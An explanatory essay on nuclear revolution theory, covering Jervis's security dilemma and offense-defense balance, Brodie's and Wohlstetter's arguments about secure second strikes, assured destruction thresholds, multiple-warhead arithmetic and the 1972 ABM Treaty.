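# Nuclear revolution theory: mutual vulnerability and the security dilemma

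## The security dilemma and the balance between attack and defense

The theory of the nuclear revolution, in international relations, explains how nuclear weapons changed war between great powers. Its central claim is that if two states can each absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, neither can win a war against the other, so each can be secure without threatening the other. Its best-known proponents are the American strategist Bernard Brodie and the political scientist Robert Jervis, and scholars still dispute it.

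The case for answering yes starts from an older problem. Countries that want only to be left alone often end up arming against each other.

### Why peaceful states arm

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) traces the security dilemma to the lack of any authority above states to enforce their agreements. Each state has to look after itself, and many of the steps it takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The dilemma hardly arises inside a country, where a householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbors. Before the First World War, however, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were partly right but tended to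 overlook that Germans already saw their own colonies and trade as hostages to the British fleet.

Two simple games bring out the logic. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. One who runs off after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. For states, cooperating means something like staying lightly armed, and defecting means arming. Players rank the outcomes like this, from best (1) to worst (4):

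| Outcome for a player | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| The player defects, the other cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 |
| The player cooperates, the other defects | 4 | 4 |

Nobody gains by cheating in the Stag Hunt, so the only reason to chase the rabbit is doubt that the others will cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, defecting is the only rational move. If the players expect to keep playing indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible and the problem looks more like the Stag Hunt. In both games the worst outcome is to cooperate while the others defect, and Jervis argues that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else.

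Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a hunter values a share of the stag at 10, a rabbit caught while the others wait at 8, a rabbit caught when everyone is chasing rabbits at 5, and getting nothing because the others left at 0. He does better by waiting for the stag only if he thinks the chance that the others will stay is above 5 in 7, or about 71 percent. This threshold shifts if only the value of being let down changes. If he has some food at home, so that being let down is worth 4 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 33 percent. If being let down means starvation, at −20, it rises to about 93 percent.

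States are usually less vulnerable than the hunters in the stag hunt, which helps to explain why international life is not worse than it is. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island, could watch disturbances on the Continent and wait until an aggressor revealed itself. Austria, with strong powers all around it, could not, and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs. But a state that is invulnerable because it is militarily stronger than everyone else gives its neighbors more to fear. Jervis thinks the best arrangement is one where a state loses little if others cheat it but a great deal if relations collapse altogether. He sees two ways of approximating this: defense being easier than attack, or mutual deterrence, where neither side can protect itself at all.

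The security dilemma describes rivalry between states that are content with what they have, and it is a poor guide to rivalry with a state that wants more. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances, partly because they blamed the First World War on needless hostility. Not every long rivalry is a security dilemma, either. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls his surprise at realizing Jervis had later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War.

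### Who has the advantage, and who can tell

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Critics have complained that scholars don't agree on how to define this offense–defense balance and don't know how to measure it. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann respond by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio of 3 means that an attacker has to outspend the defender three to one.

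Jervis separates two questions about the balance between attack and defense. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to strike first or to wait.

The cost-exchange ratio, meaning what one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends, determines whether an arms race dies out or escalates. Suppose countries A and B hold forces that can either attack or defend, and each wants only to regain the security it had before the other's latest purchase. A spends $100 million. If the ratio is 0.5, B restores its position for $50 million, A responds with $25 million, B with $12.5 million, and so on. The purchases shrink toward zero, and A ends up having spent about $133 million and B about $67 million. If the ratio is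 1.5, B needs $150 million to offset the first $100 million, A then needs $225 million, and the fifth purchase costs $506 million. No level of arms satisfies both countries. In general, for a ratio *r* below 1, the two countries' new spending adds up to 100/(1 − *r*) million dollars, and for a ratio of 1 or more it grows without limit.

Real governments do not respond this mechanically. Jervis adds the condition that both sides have reasonable security requirements, since a state that insists on a large margin of safety will keep buying arms however cheap defense is. The ratio may also change as spending grows. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* models ground invasions and cyberattacks and finds that when both sides invest more, attack benefits at low levels of spending and defense at high levels.

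Crises are more dangerous when striking first brings an advantage. If the side that moves first can wreck the other's forces, a government that fears war has a reason to start one, and it knows that its opponent has the same reason. Jervis compares this situation to a policeman in a dark alley facing a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. An advantage in striking first often goes along with a high cost of offsetting a rival's military spending, but it need not. A country might offset its rival's spending cheaply every year and still park its bombers in the open on a few airfields, where a first strike would destroy them. It would then face very dangerous crises even though its arms race was calm.

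*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a shift toward attack can sometimes make states better off. It models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defense has a large advantage, because a little arming is enough to keep the peace. As the balance shifts toward attack, their welfare follows a U shape, falling at first and then rising.

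The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The example of the arms race between A and B depends on B being able to use its new forces for an invasion as well. If B had spent its $50 million on fixed forts, A would have had no reason to respond. Forts, coastal guns and warning systems can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy its land. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbors', which made it harder to supply an invasion by rail in either direction. When such differences are visible, states content with the status quo can recognize each other, an aggressor's purchases give warning, and governments can bargain over particular weapons. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan gained security at home, and its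 navy was too small to beat the American one anywhere else.

Skeptics at the disarmament talks between the world wars replied that any weapon can be used for either attack or defense, and they were partly right. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, countered that some weapons are clearly offensive and others clearly defensive, even if the boundary is blurred. That seems right, but a harder problem is that peaceful states sometimes want offensive weapons too. They may find defense too expensive, expect to have to retake lost ground, or have promised to help an ally by attacking its enemy.

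### Four worlds, and the case of 1914

Put together, the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | World 1: doubly dangerous | World 2: a security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | World 3: no security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and there is warning | World 4: doubly stable |

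Jervis thinks World 2 comes closest to most of history, because attacking is usually harder than defending but armies and mobile guns can do both. His example of World 1 is Europe before 1914, although its technology put it in World 4. Trenches and machine guns would have let France and Germany each make its frontier nearly impregnable without threatening the other, but their leaders believed that attack had the advantage.

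The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, collected evidence that European militaries before the First World War believed attack had the advantage. Every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913, although the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had all shown what entrenched defenders could do. The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that better guns must favor the attack. He imagined two thousand men attacking one thousand. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire a thousand more bullets than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire ten thousand more. Foch's calculation leaves out the advantage defenders have when they fire from cover at men crossing open ground.

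Jervis argues that the continental armies felt they had to move first in the summer of 1914 because they believed attack had the advantage. The same governments behaved differently at sea, where they thought defense was strong. Everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in port, so at the outbreak of war each navy prepared to defend itself while the armies attacked.

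Later research has complicated this case. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues from newer evidence that German leaders expected a long and bloody war, provoked it to dominate the continent, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first. If so, 1914 was largely a case of aggression, which the security dilemma does not explain. In his introduction to the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Jervis doubted that scholars would ever reach a lasting consensus. Much of the forum concerns preventive war, in which a state fights now because it expects to be weaker later, as distinct from preemptive war, in which it attacks because striking first gives an advantage. The usual view is that Germany wanted to fight before Russian rearmament peaked in 1917, and the contributors disagree about whether Russia and France reasoned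 the same way. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, starts from the paradox that all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favorable moment for war.

A preventive motive weakens the explanation that armies raced to strike first, but the belief that attack was strong still matters. Van Evera points out that when attack is strong, a small change in the ratio of forces greatly affects who can conquer whom, so a neighbor's rearmament looks more dangerous. It is probably fairest to read 1914 as showing how mistaken beliefs can sharpen a rivalry, and as weak evidence that the security dilemma caused the war. Jervis conceded as early as 1978 that his theory could not easily explain how the same powers had got through several earlier crises without war.

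### The vocabulary of nuclear forces

Jervis sorts nuclear arsenals into the same four worlds and counts mutual vulnerability as equivalent to a defensive advantage. Which world an arsenal belongs to depends a good deal on where its weapons are based, whether an enemy can find them, and how quickly they can be launched.

Long-range land-based missiles can reach another continent in about half an hour. Many sit in silos, which are hardened underground shafts. A silo cannot move and an enemy will know where it is, so it survives only if the warheads sent against it are too inaccurate, too weak or too few. Suppose each side has 100 silos holding one missile each, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If each missile carries a single warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while the other side still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads that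 can hit separate targets, 20 missiles are enough to destroy all 100 silos, and the attacker keeps 80 in reserve. Such warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, and they can make it tempting to attack an arsenal that nobody would otherwise have reason to attack.

Mobile launchers, usually heavy trucks that each carry a missile, rely on movement instead of armor for protection. A near miss would wreck one, but the attacker has to find it first. Submarines rely even more on being hard to find. They hide their missiles under the sea, where anti-submarine forces are the main threat to them. Bombers take hours to reach their targets, and a government can call them back after takeoff, which it cannot do with a missile. Bombers are very vulnerable on the ground, so an air force that fears a surprise attack keeps some ready to take off at short notice.

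Early-warning systems use satellites to detect the heat of a missile launch and radars to track the warheads afterwards. They allow a government to adopt a policy called launch on warning, in which it fires its silo-based missiles before the incoming warheads land, so the attacker hits empty silos. Under this policy, leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to launch, based on sensor data that could be wrong.

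Missile defenses try to intercept warheads in flight. A defense around missile silos helps a country keep its ability to retaliate, while a defense around cities weakens the other side's retaliation. For that reason, some arms controllers in the 1970s accepted defenses around silos but opposed them around cities.

Strategists also distinguish attacks by target. Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, and a first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy those weapons before the enemy uses them. A state has a secure second strike if its forces could survive any first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. The alternative to counterforce is to aim at cities, which is technically much easier because cities are large and don't move. Warheads aimed at silos must be accurate and must arrive before the missiles launch.

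## Brodie's argument and the secure second strike

In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued for a secure second strike at a time when only the United States had atomic bombs and no rocket could cross an ocean. The essay was a chapter of *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which five Yale scholars wrote in the months after Hiroshima. Brodie was arguing against the idea, especially common among the scientists who had built the bomb, that it favors whoever uses it first.

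### The unstated assumption

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, put that idea most forcefully. In a November 1945 talk, published as *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer 1946), he called the bomb "a weapon for aggressors" and held that surprise and terror were built into it. He expected any future war to involve thousands of bombs, because they would be cheap. He thought each would cost about a thousandth of the figure reached by dividing the project's two billion dollars by the two bombs dropped on Japan. Yet he also hoped that so great and new a danger might push nations to take joint responsibility for atomic energy and eventually give up war.

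Brodie agreed with the scientists about most of the physical facts. He thought that a few planes could destroy a city, that no specific defense was in sight, and that the great powers were already within bombing range of each other. Even a defense that shot down nine planes out of ten would not save cities from an attack with hundreds or thousands of bombs.

But he noticed that Oppenheimer's conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that the attacker need not fear retaliation. If the victim can hit back, an attacker gains very little by destroying the victim's cities some hours or days before losing its own. Brodie considered whether the attacker could reduce its losses by evacuating its cities. It could not do so in advance, because the other side would notice and do the same. It would have to start evacuating as its bombs fell, and the number of people it saved would depend on how long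 the retaliation took. The buildings and industry would still be lost. Brodie concluded that the winner of such a war would suffer far more physical destruction than any defeated country in history, including Germany in 1945, and that no victory would be worth that much destruction.

Brodie argued that the first task of American security policy was to guarantee that the country could retaliate after an attack. Armed forces had existed mainly to win wars, but he wrote that from now on their chief purpose "must be to avert them."

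Brodie thought deterrence could work without certain retaliation. A good chance of retaliation was enough, or even the attacker's belief that there was a good chance, and the more horrible the consequences, the smaller the chance needed. He also thought it would make relatively little difference if one side had more bombs than the other, provided both had made arrangements that came as close as possible to guaranteeing retaliation. If an attacker could use the bomb without fear of a reply, he expected it to encourage aggression.

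Brodie wanted the retaliatory force kept apart from the rest of the country, so that nobody could divert it to rescue work in bombed cities. It would be spread over many large reservations, with its own communications and with the bombs and their carriers underground. Its commander should have the authority to act once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because by then the government might be dead or unable to reach him. Brodie also thought a fleet armed with atomic bombs would give an attacker one more reason to hesitate, because an attacker cannot plot a fleet at sea on a map. Missile submarines later did this job much better than surface ships could have.

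Some planners wanted to protect cities by rebuilding them as long ribbons or scattered cells, which some estimated would cost $300 billion. Brodie pointed out that one bomb could largely destroy a city three miles square, and that three could destroy a city nine miles long and one mile wide. The two extra bombs would cost almost nothing compared with rebuilding the city, so the cost-exchange ratio overwhelmingly favored the attacker.

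In his introduction to *The Absolute Weapon*, Frederick Dunn described an obstacle to the abolition of nuclear weapons that Oppenheimer hoped for. The more states kept a promise not to build bombs, the more a state that secretly broke it would gain, much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Brodie was open to international control, but he thought a concealed monopoly would be one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. He also argued that two great powers at war were more likely to leave the bomb unused if both had plenty of bombs from the start than if neither had any. Without bombs at the start, they would race to build them, and the first to succeed would be tempted to use them before the other caught up.

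### What the bomb does not prevent

Brodie did not believe that the bomb had made war impossible. Europeans in the 1930s had dreaded another war more than any earlier generation had, and they got one anyway. Hitler had used their obvious fear to win territory by threats, and Brodie thought atomic bombs might make such blackmail more tempting. A great power could safely bully its weak neighbors for a while, until relations grew so bad that nobody could avoid a war. He also conceded that irresponsible or desperate men might again come to rule powerful states, but he hoped that at least their generals would no longer believe they could attack without heavy losses.

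The economist Jacob Viner (1946) reached a similar position independently of the book. His paper *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* appeared in the same symposium as Oppenheimer's talk, and Brodie credited him with the idea that surprise matters less than people assumed. Viner doubted the view, apparently shared by everyone, that striking first was an advantage, because states would not keep all their atomic weapons in one place. He saw no real defense for cities, thought world government unlikely, and expected peace to rest on diplomacy among the great powers.

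Viner thought a small country able to make atomic bombs would stop being a mere pawn. Brodie thought such a country would hardly dare to threaten a great neighbor that was sure to overrun it, since the neighbor could warn that it would treat the country harshly during the occupation. In *Brodie at the Beginning*, Krepon (2014) acknowledges that Brodie got some predictions wrong but thinks nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future.

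### When a first strike pays

Brodie argued in words, but a simple inequality captures the core of his reasoning. Let π be the chance that a first strike completely disarms the enemy, V what the attacker gains if it does, and D what the attacker loses if it fails and the enemy retaliates. Compared with staying at peace, the attack is worth πV − (1 − π)D on average. It pays only if

πV > (1 − π)D

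The smallest gain that justifies an attack is therefore D(1 − π)/π. If D is 1,000, the results look like this:

| Chance of disarming the enemy (π) | Gain needed to justify attacking |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | about 111 |
| 0.99 | about 10 |
| 0.999 | about 1 |

An attacker who is 90 percent sure of success still needs a gain worth about a ninth of the damage it would suffer from retaliation. If D stands for the loss of most of a country's cities, it is hard to think of a territorial gain that large. This supports Brodie's claim that retaliation need not be certain, and it fits his view of superiority, since extra bombs help an attacker only so far as they raise π. But the table also shows how quickly deterrence can weaken when a disarming strike becomes nearly reliable. Raising π from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the necessary gain by a factor of eleven.

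The most serious omission is fear of being struck first. Suppose a government has nothing to gain from war, so V is zero, but thinks there is a chance *q* that the enemy will attack if it waits, which would also cost it 1,000. At π = 0.9, striking first costs it 100 on average and waiting costs 1,000*q*, so striking first looks better once it puts *q* above 10 percent. If π is zero, striking first costs the full 1,000, and waiting is better unless the attack is certain. This is the main reason a secure second strike should calm a crisis as well as discourage a planned attack. The result depends on the enemy's retaliation being as bad as its first strike. If retaliation would be much weaker, a sufficiently frightened government might still prefer to strike first.

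The inequality also takes π as known, but leaders act on their own estimate of it. A general who believes π is 0.99 when it is really 0.9 will attack for a prize less than a tenth as large as the one needed to justify an attack. The formula leaves out accidents, false alarms, and rulers who don't weigh costs at all. It also treats retaliation as all or nothing, although a real first strike might leave the enemy with anywhere from two to two hundred warheads.

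### Possessing bombs and being able to retaliate

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and had launched Sputnik, and many Western commentators assumed that neither side could attack the other. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, thought this did not follow. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike back after being attacked. He argued that only the ability to strike back deters an attack, and that a country does not acquire it by matching its rival's weapons, because one outdated bomb from an obsolete plane might destroy a great many modern bombers and missiles on the ground.

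Wohlstetter's main example came from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. He put each bomber's chance of surviving such an attack at about one in a million, even if each sat at a separate base in an extremely strong shelter. The chance that any of the ten survives is then about one in 100,000. With D at 1,000, the gain needed to justify an attack falls to 0.01, or effectively nothing. A few bombers might already be in the air, but Wohlstetter expected them to do little damage against an alert air defense.

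He listed six hurdles that a force has to clear in order to strike second:

| The force must | An example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Operate safely and affordably in peacetime | Missiles on trucks, or armed bombers constantly in the air, bring more risk of accidents |
| Survive the attack | Bombers on the ground may get no useful warning of missiles fired from the sea |
| Decide to retaliate and pass on the order | The enemy may destroy communication centers and jam links to submarines and aircraft |
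| Reach enemy territory | Most American bombers needed tankers or overseas bases, many of them close to the Soviet Union |
| Get through air and missile defenses | Missiles small enough to hide or move carry fewer decoys |
| Destroy the target despite shelters | Five half-megaton weapons might kill half of a city of 900,000, but against strong blast shelters it would take about 60 |

A weapon has to clear all six hurdles, so modest failure rates compound. If each hurdle stops one in five of the weapons that reach it, about 26 percent of the force gets through. If the enemy's attack destroys 95 percent of the force and the other five hurdles each stop one in five, less than 2 percent gets through.

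Measures that help at one hurdle often hurt at another. Brodie's scattered reservations, with commanders who could act alone, would do well at surviving and at getting an order through, but Wohlstetter warned that extreme decentralization of control raises the risk of accidents in peacetime. Scattering the force also costs more than it first appears. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and an intercontinental missile costing about $16 million might destroy it if scattering were its only protection. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at roughly ten to one in the attacker's favor. Keeping bombers in the air was also difficult. In 1956 the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 percent of the time, though many people believed that a third of the American bomber force was airborne and ready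 for combat at any moment.

He was equally skeptical of the Thor and Jupiter missiles that Washington was about to station in Europe as a visible answer to Soviet rockets. They had to be based close to the Soviet Union, where there would be little warning of an attack and the Soviets could deliver perhaps 50 to 100 times as much explosive power as at intercontinental range. Because the missiles would not survive such an attack, they could not deter it.

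Wohlstetter also questioned how governments would weigh the risks. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. If Soviet planners thought they could keep their losses well below that, and feared an American attack or a revolt in Eastern Europe if they waited, a surprise attack might seem the smaller risk. This is the fear term from the inequality, with a lower D than most Western writers assumed.

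Wohlstetter's objection applies more to the commentators of the 1950s than to Brodie, who had centered his argument on the survival of the retaliatory force and had written that everything depended on how well the intended victim prepared. Wohlstetter also thought a retaliatory force could be made to survive. In the version *Foreign Affairs* published in January 1959, he added that guaranteeing great damage to an attacker is much easier than protecting cities against a surprise attack. A country can disperse, shelter or move its missiles, and only some of them have to survive. By the late 1960s, American officials generally believed that both superpowers had forces able to survive a first strike. Better sensors have since made such forces harder to hide.

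### How much damage is enough

If only part of a force will survive and get through, planners need to know how large that part has to be. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known answer in the early 1960s. *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (Glaser and Fetter 2016) explains that he defined "assured destruction" as the ability to destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry in retaliation. American analysts calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would be enough. With a Soviet population of roughly 230 million, this level of destruction meant about 46 to 58 million deaths, around twice the Soviet losses that Wohlstetter had in mind.

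The threshold mostly marked the point beyond which additional warheads would add little damage, since the first ones would go to the largest cities. It did not come from any study of what Soviet leaders would tolerate.

The estimate of 200 warheads rested mainly on blast effects, which analysts scaled up from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Much larger weapons also start fires over a wider area than they flatten. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, note that a one-megaton explosion at the most destructive height would destroy all brick houses out to about three and a half miles and set fabric and paper alight out to about six, an area almost three times as large. The fires can merge into a firestorm that kills everyone inside it. Estimates from the 1980s that included fire found that 70 one-megaton weapons could kill 20 percent of the Soviet population and 40 could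 kill 20 percent of Americans.

The lower numbers make a secure second strike much easier to achieve. Suppose a country has 1,000 one-megaton warheads, and half of those that survive a first strike reach their targets. To deliver 200 warheads, it needs 40 percent of its arsenal to survive. To deliver 70, it needs 14 percent, and to deliver 40, it needs 8 percent.

The exact threshold for assured destruction hardly mattered for the Cold War superpowers. Glaser and Fetter point out that neither side could keep its losses below even McNamara's high figure, so a lower one would have led to the same conclusion. When a state has a small arsenal, the choice of threshold can determine whether it is capable of assured destruction. When Glaser and Fetter wrote, China had about 45 missiles able to reach American cities, with the destructive power of 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. By McNamara's standard,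 the United States could deny China assured destruction by cutting its retaliation roughly in half, which Glaser and Fetter thought American forces could easily do. But if losing two or three cities is already unacceptable, the United States would have had to stop nearly every missile.

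## Why Jervis treated mutual vulnerability as an advantage for the defense

When two countries each have a secure second strike, neither can protect its cities. Jervis wrote in 1978 that this impossibility of defense was "a triumph not of the offense, but of deterrence." He argued that this situation is equivalent to one where defense is easier than attack, so mutually vulnerable states have the same reasons to relax as states behind strong fortifications.

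### Four reasons, and what each one assumes

Jervis's first reason is that mutual vulnerability makes security cheap. When he wrote, the United States spent less than one percent of its gross national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. Most of that money went to redundant systems as insurance against the worst cases planners could imagine.

This holds only if the damage needed for deterrence does not grow with the rival's arsenal. An army usually has to grow when the army facing it does, but buying missiles does not give a country more cities to lose. Charles Glaser makes a similar point in the *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's 1989 book about nuclear weapons. A country has somewhere between tens and a few hundred cities and industrial hubs whose loss would ruin it, and each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 long-range warheads. If deterrence requires 200 warheads to arrive,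 an attacker must stop 98 percent of 10,000, or 99 percent if the victim doubles its arsenal. However, the one percent of national product protected only the United States itself. Jervis acknowledged that both superpowers' allies and interests abroad could bring them into conflict even if neither wanted to expand.

Jervis also argued that both sides can be secure at the same time, since each can have a secure second strike. This requires that the weapons protecting one side's ability to retaliate not threaten the other's. Missiles hidden on submarines meet this condition if the other side's missiles are also hidden on submarines, but missiles accurate enough to destroy silos do not if the other side relies on silos.

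Third, a second-strike capability survives wide changes in the other side's forces. If one country spends heavily on the ability to disarm its rival, the rival can cancel the effort by protecting its own weapons for much less money, and it need not hurry. This requires a cost-exchange ratio well below 1 and a rival rich and skilled enough to respond. In 1989 Jervis argued that the Soviet Union would always be rich and skilled enough, because nuclear arms were not very expensive and the American lead in technology was not very large.

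Austin Long, a nuclear strategist who has advised the US Joint Staff, disputes this in Strategic Simplicity's *Variable MADness*. He cites CIA estimates from the mid-1980s that the Soviets had been spending 16 to 18 percent of their GDP on defense, probably at least double the American share, and argues that they were still falling behind in quiet submarines and accurate missiles. A reader replied under the essay that the Soviets strained themselves trying to match American forces, and that keeping a second strike would have been much simpler. The reply is partly persuasive, because Long's percentages cover the whole defense budget and are little help in estimating the cost of a second strike alone. But Jervis conceded in Gavin's roundtable that he had assumed both sides could easily keep secure forces, and that this was untrue of the Soviet Union.

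Finally, Jervis argued that nobody gains by striking first in a crisis. This assumes that a first strike would do little to reduce the attacker's own losses. Suppose a country would lose 55 million people if its enemy struck first and 50 million in retaliation if it struck first. Attacking would save lives on average only if its government were more than 91 percent sure that the enemy was about to attack. If the first strike cut the deaths from retaliation to 10 million, 18 percent would be enough. Jervis's argument can therefore fail even when a first strike would leave the enemy able to kill millions.

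### Why city defenses count as offensive

Jervis argues that when states cannot protect their civilians, a force aimed at cities helps to preserve the status quo. Destroying an enemy's cities would bring such terrible retaliation that a state can credibly threaten to do so only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. It could not use the same threat to make a rival give up a position the rival already held. Most statesmen between the world wars, by contrast, reasonably thought that weapons threatening civilians were offensive.

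By the same logic, a state threatens others when it takes its own population out of danger. Suppose country A builds interceptors that could stop nearly every missile country B would have left after A struck first. A may want only to protect its people, but B can see that A could now attack and survive. Shelters for A's city dwellers would have a similar effect, as would warheads accurate enough to destroy B's missiles in their silos. Jervis thought seeking this kind of protection would create a severe security dilemma even if the state had no aggressive plans.

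The reversal affects how strategists classify similar weapons. A missile with several warheads that all fall around one target is better able to get through a city's defenses, which supports retaliation. If each warhead can hit a separate target, the missile can also threaten several silos. Many analysts in the 1970s favored the first type and opposed the second. Hardened silos and warning systems count as defensive because they protect missiles without making a first strike easier. Land-based missiles are ambiguous, since a country can use them to retaliate against cities or to start a war by attacking silos.

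Jervis classed submarine missiles as defensive. He thought they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, which is no longer true of the American Trident II. More importantly, he argued that one side's submarine missiles are of little use against the other's, because an attacker needs anti-submarine forces to find the submarines. If both superpowers relied on submarines, each could decide how many missiles to build without considering the other's total, and there would be much less reason for an arms race.

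Jervis saw two complications. A state has to study how to hunt submarines to know whether its own are safe. The US Navy also expected to fight Soviet attack submarines in the Atlantic during a long war in Europe, and the skills needed for that might also endanger Soviet missile submarines. Jervis thought the two missions were different enough to separate, though with difficulty. He suggested that the United States might give up some ability to protect shipping in order to reassure the Soviets.

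The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses the same argument to criticize American plans for missile defense and nuclear modernization. It holds that once a country has a survivable force, further capability makes it no safer and "signals offensive intent" to its rivals.

### What multiple warheads change

The effect of multiple warheads depends partly on how reliable they are. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each missile silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. If the warheads fail independently, a silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, chance of surviving both.

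| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos it covers | Missiles the victim has left | Missiles the attacker has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 520 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 667 | 1,000 | 40 | 333 |
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 40 | 800 |

With one warhead per missile and two warheads aimed at each silo, the attacker uses its whole force to destroy about 480 missiles and has none left against the victim's remaining 520. Aiming one warhead at each silo would destroy about 800, but the attacker would still have no missiles left against the victim's 200. With ten warheads per missile and two aimed at each silo, the attacker uses a fifth of its force and leaves the victim with about 40 missiles. The break-even point, where each missile fired destroys one missile on average, is slightly above two warheads per missile.

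The same arithmetic gives a cost-exchange ratio, counted in missiles. With single warheads, 100 new missiles on one side can destroy 48 on the other, so the other side needs 48 more to restore its position. At that ratio of 0.48, the arms race ends after the two sides have added about 192 missiles in total. With ten warheads per missile, 100 new missiles can destroy 480, as long as there are enough silos to aim at, and the ratio is 4.8. A country that faced 1,000 such missiles and wanted 520 of its own to survive would need 5,320 silos, and its rival would have good reason to feel threatened by the missiles in them.

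The number of surviving missiles also depends on accuracy. If each warhead had only a 50 percent chance of destroying its silo, a quarter of the silos would survive, leaving the victim with 250 missiles instead of 40.

Even in the ten-warhead case, the 40 surviving missiles would carry 400 warheads, so a planned attack might still seem irrational. The danger is greater in a crisis, because each government would know that whichever side fired first would have 800 missiles left and the other would have 40.

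### Nuclear forces in the four worlds

Jervis gave each of his four worlds a nuclear counterpart:

| World | Nuclear forces that would produce it |
|---|---|
| 1: Attack has the advantage, and forces look alike | Vulnerable weapons aimed at similar weapons, or silo missiles with many warheads on both sides |
| 2: Defense has the advantage, and forces look alike | Well-protected silo missiles with single warheads, or any secure missiles if both sides prepare for limited nuclear strikes |
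| 3: Attack has the advantage, and observers can tell forces apart | Missile submarines on both sides, with anti-submarine forces able to find them |
| 4: Defense has the advantage, and observers can tell forces apart | Missile submarines that nobody can find, with neither side taking limited strikes seriously |

The bombers and early missiles of the 1950s were vulnerable enough to create the conditions of World 1. Jervis thought the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how vulnerable the weapons were, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. Once leaders did understand, they replaced the vulnerable weapons.

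Jervis considered World 3 unlikely but easy to destabilize. A state could show good intentions by leaving its rival's submarines alone. But people want more protection than an enemy's fear of retaliation provides, and a state that knows it is peaceful will tend to assume that its rival won't mind having its submarines hunted. World 4 is the safest, although Jervis expected security dilemmas to persist there over everything except the defense of the homeland.

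### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Six years before Jervis's article, the superpowers had signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), which followed much of this logic. Each promised not to build a missile defense of its national territory or a base for one. Each could defend one area around its capital and another around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area apiece, and the United States chose its silos while the Soviet Union chose Moscow. According to the official summary, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each country "leaves unchallenged" the ability of the other's retaliatory missiles to get through.

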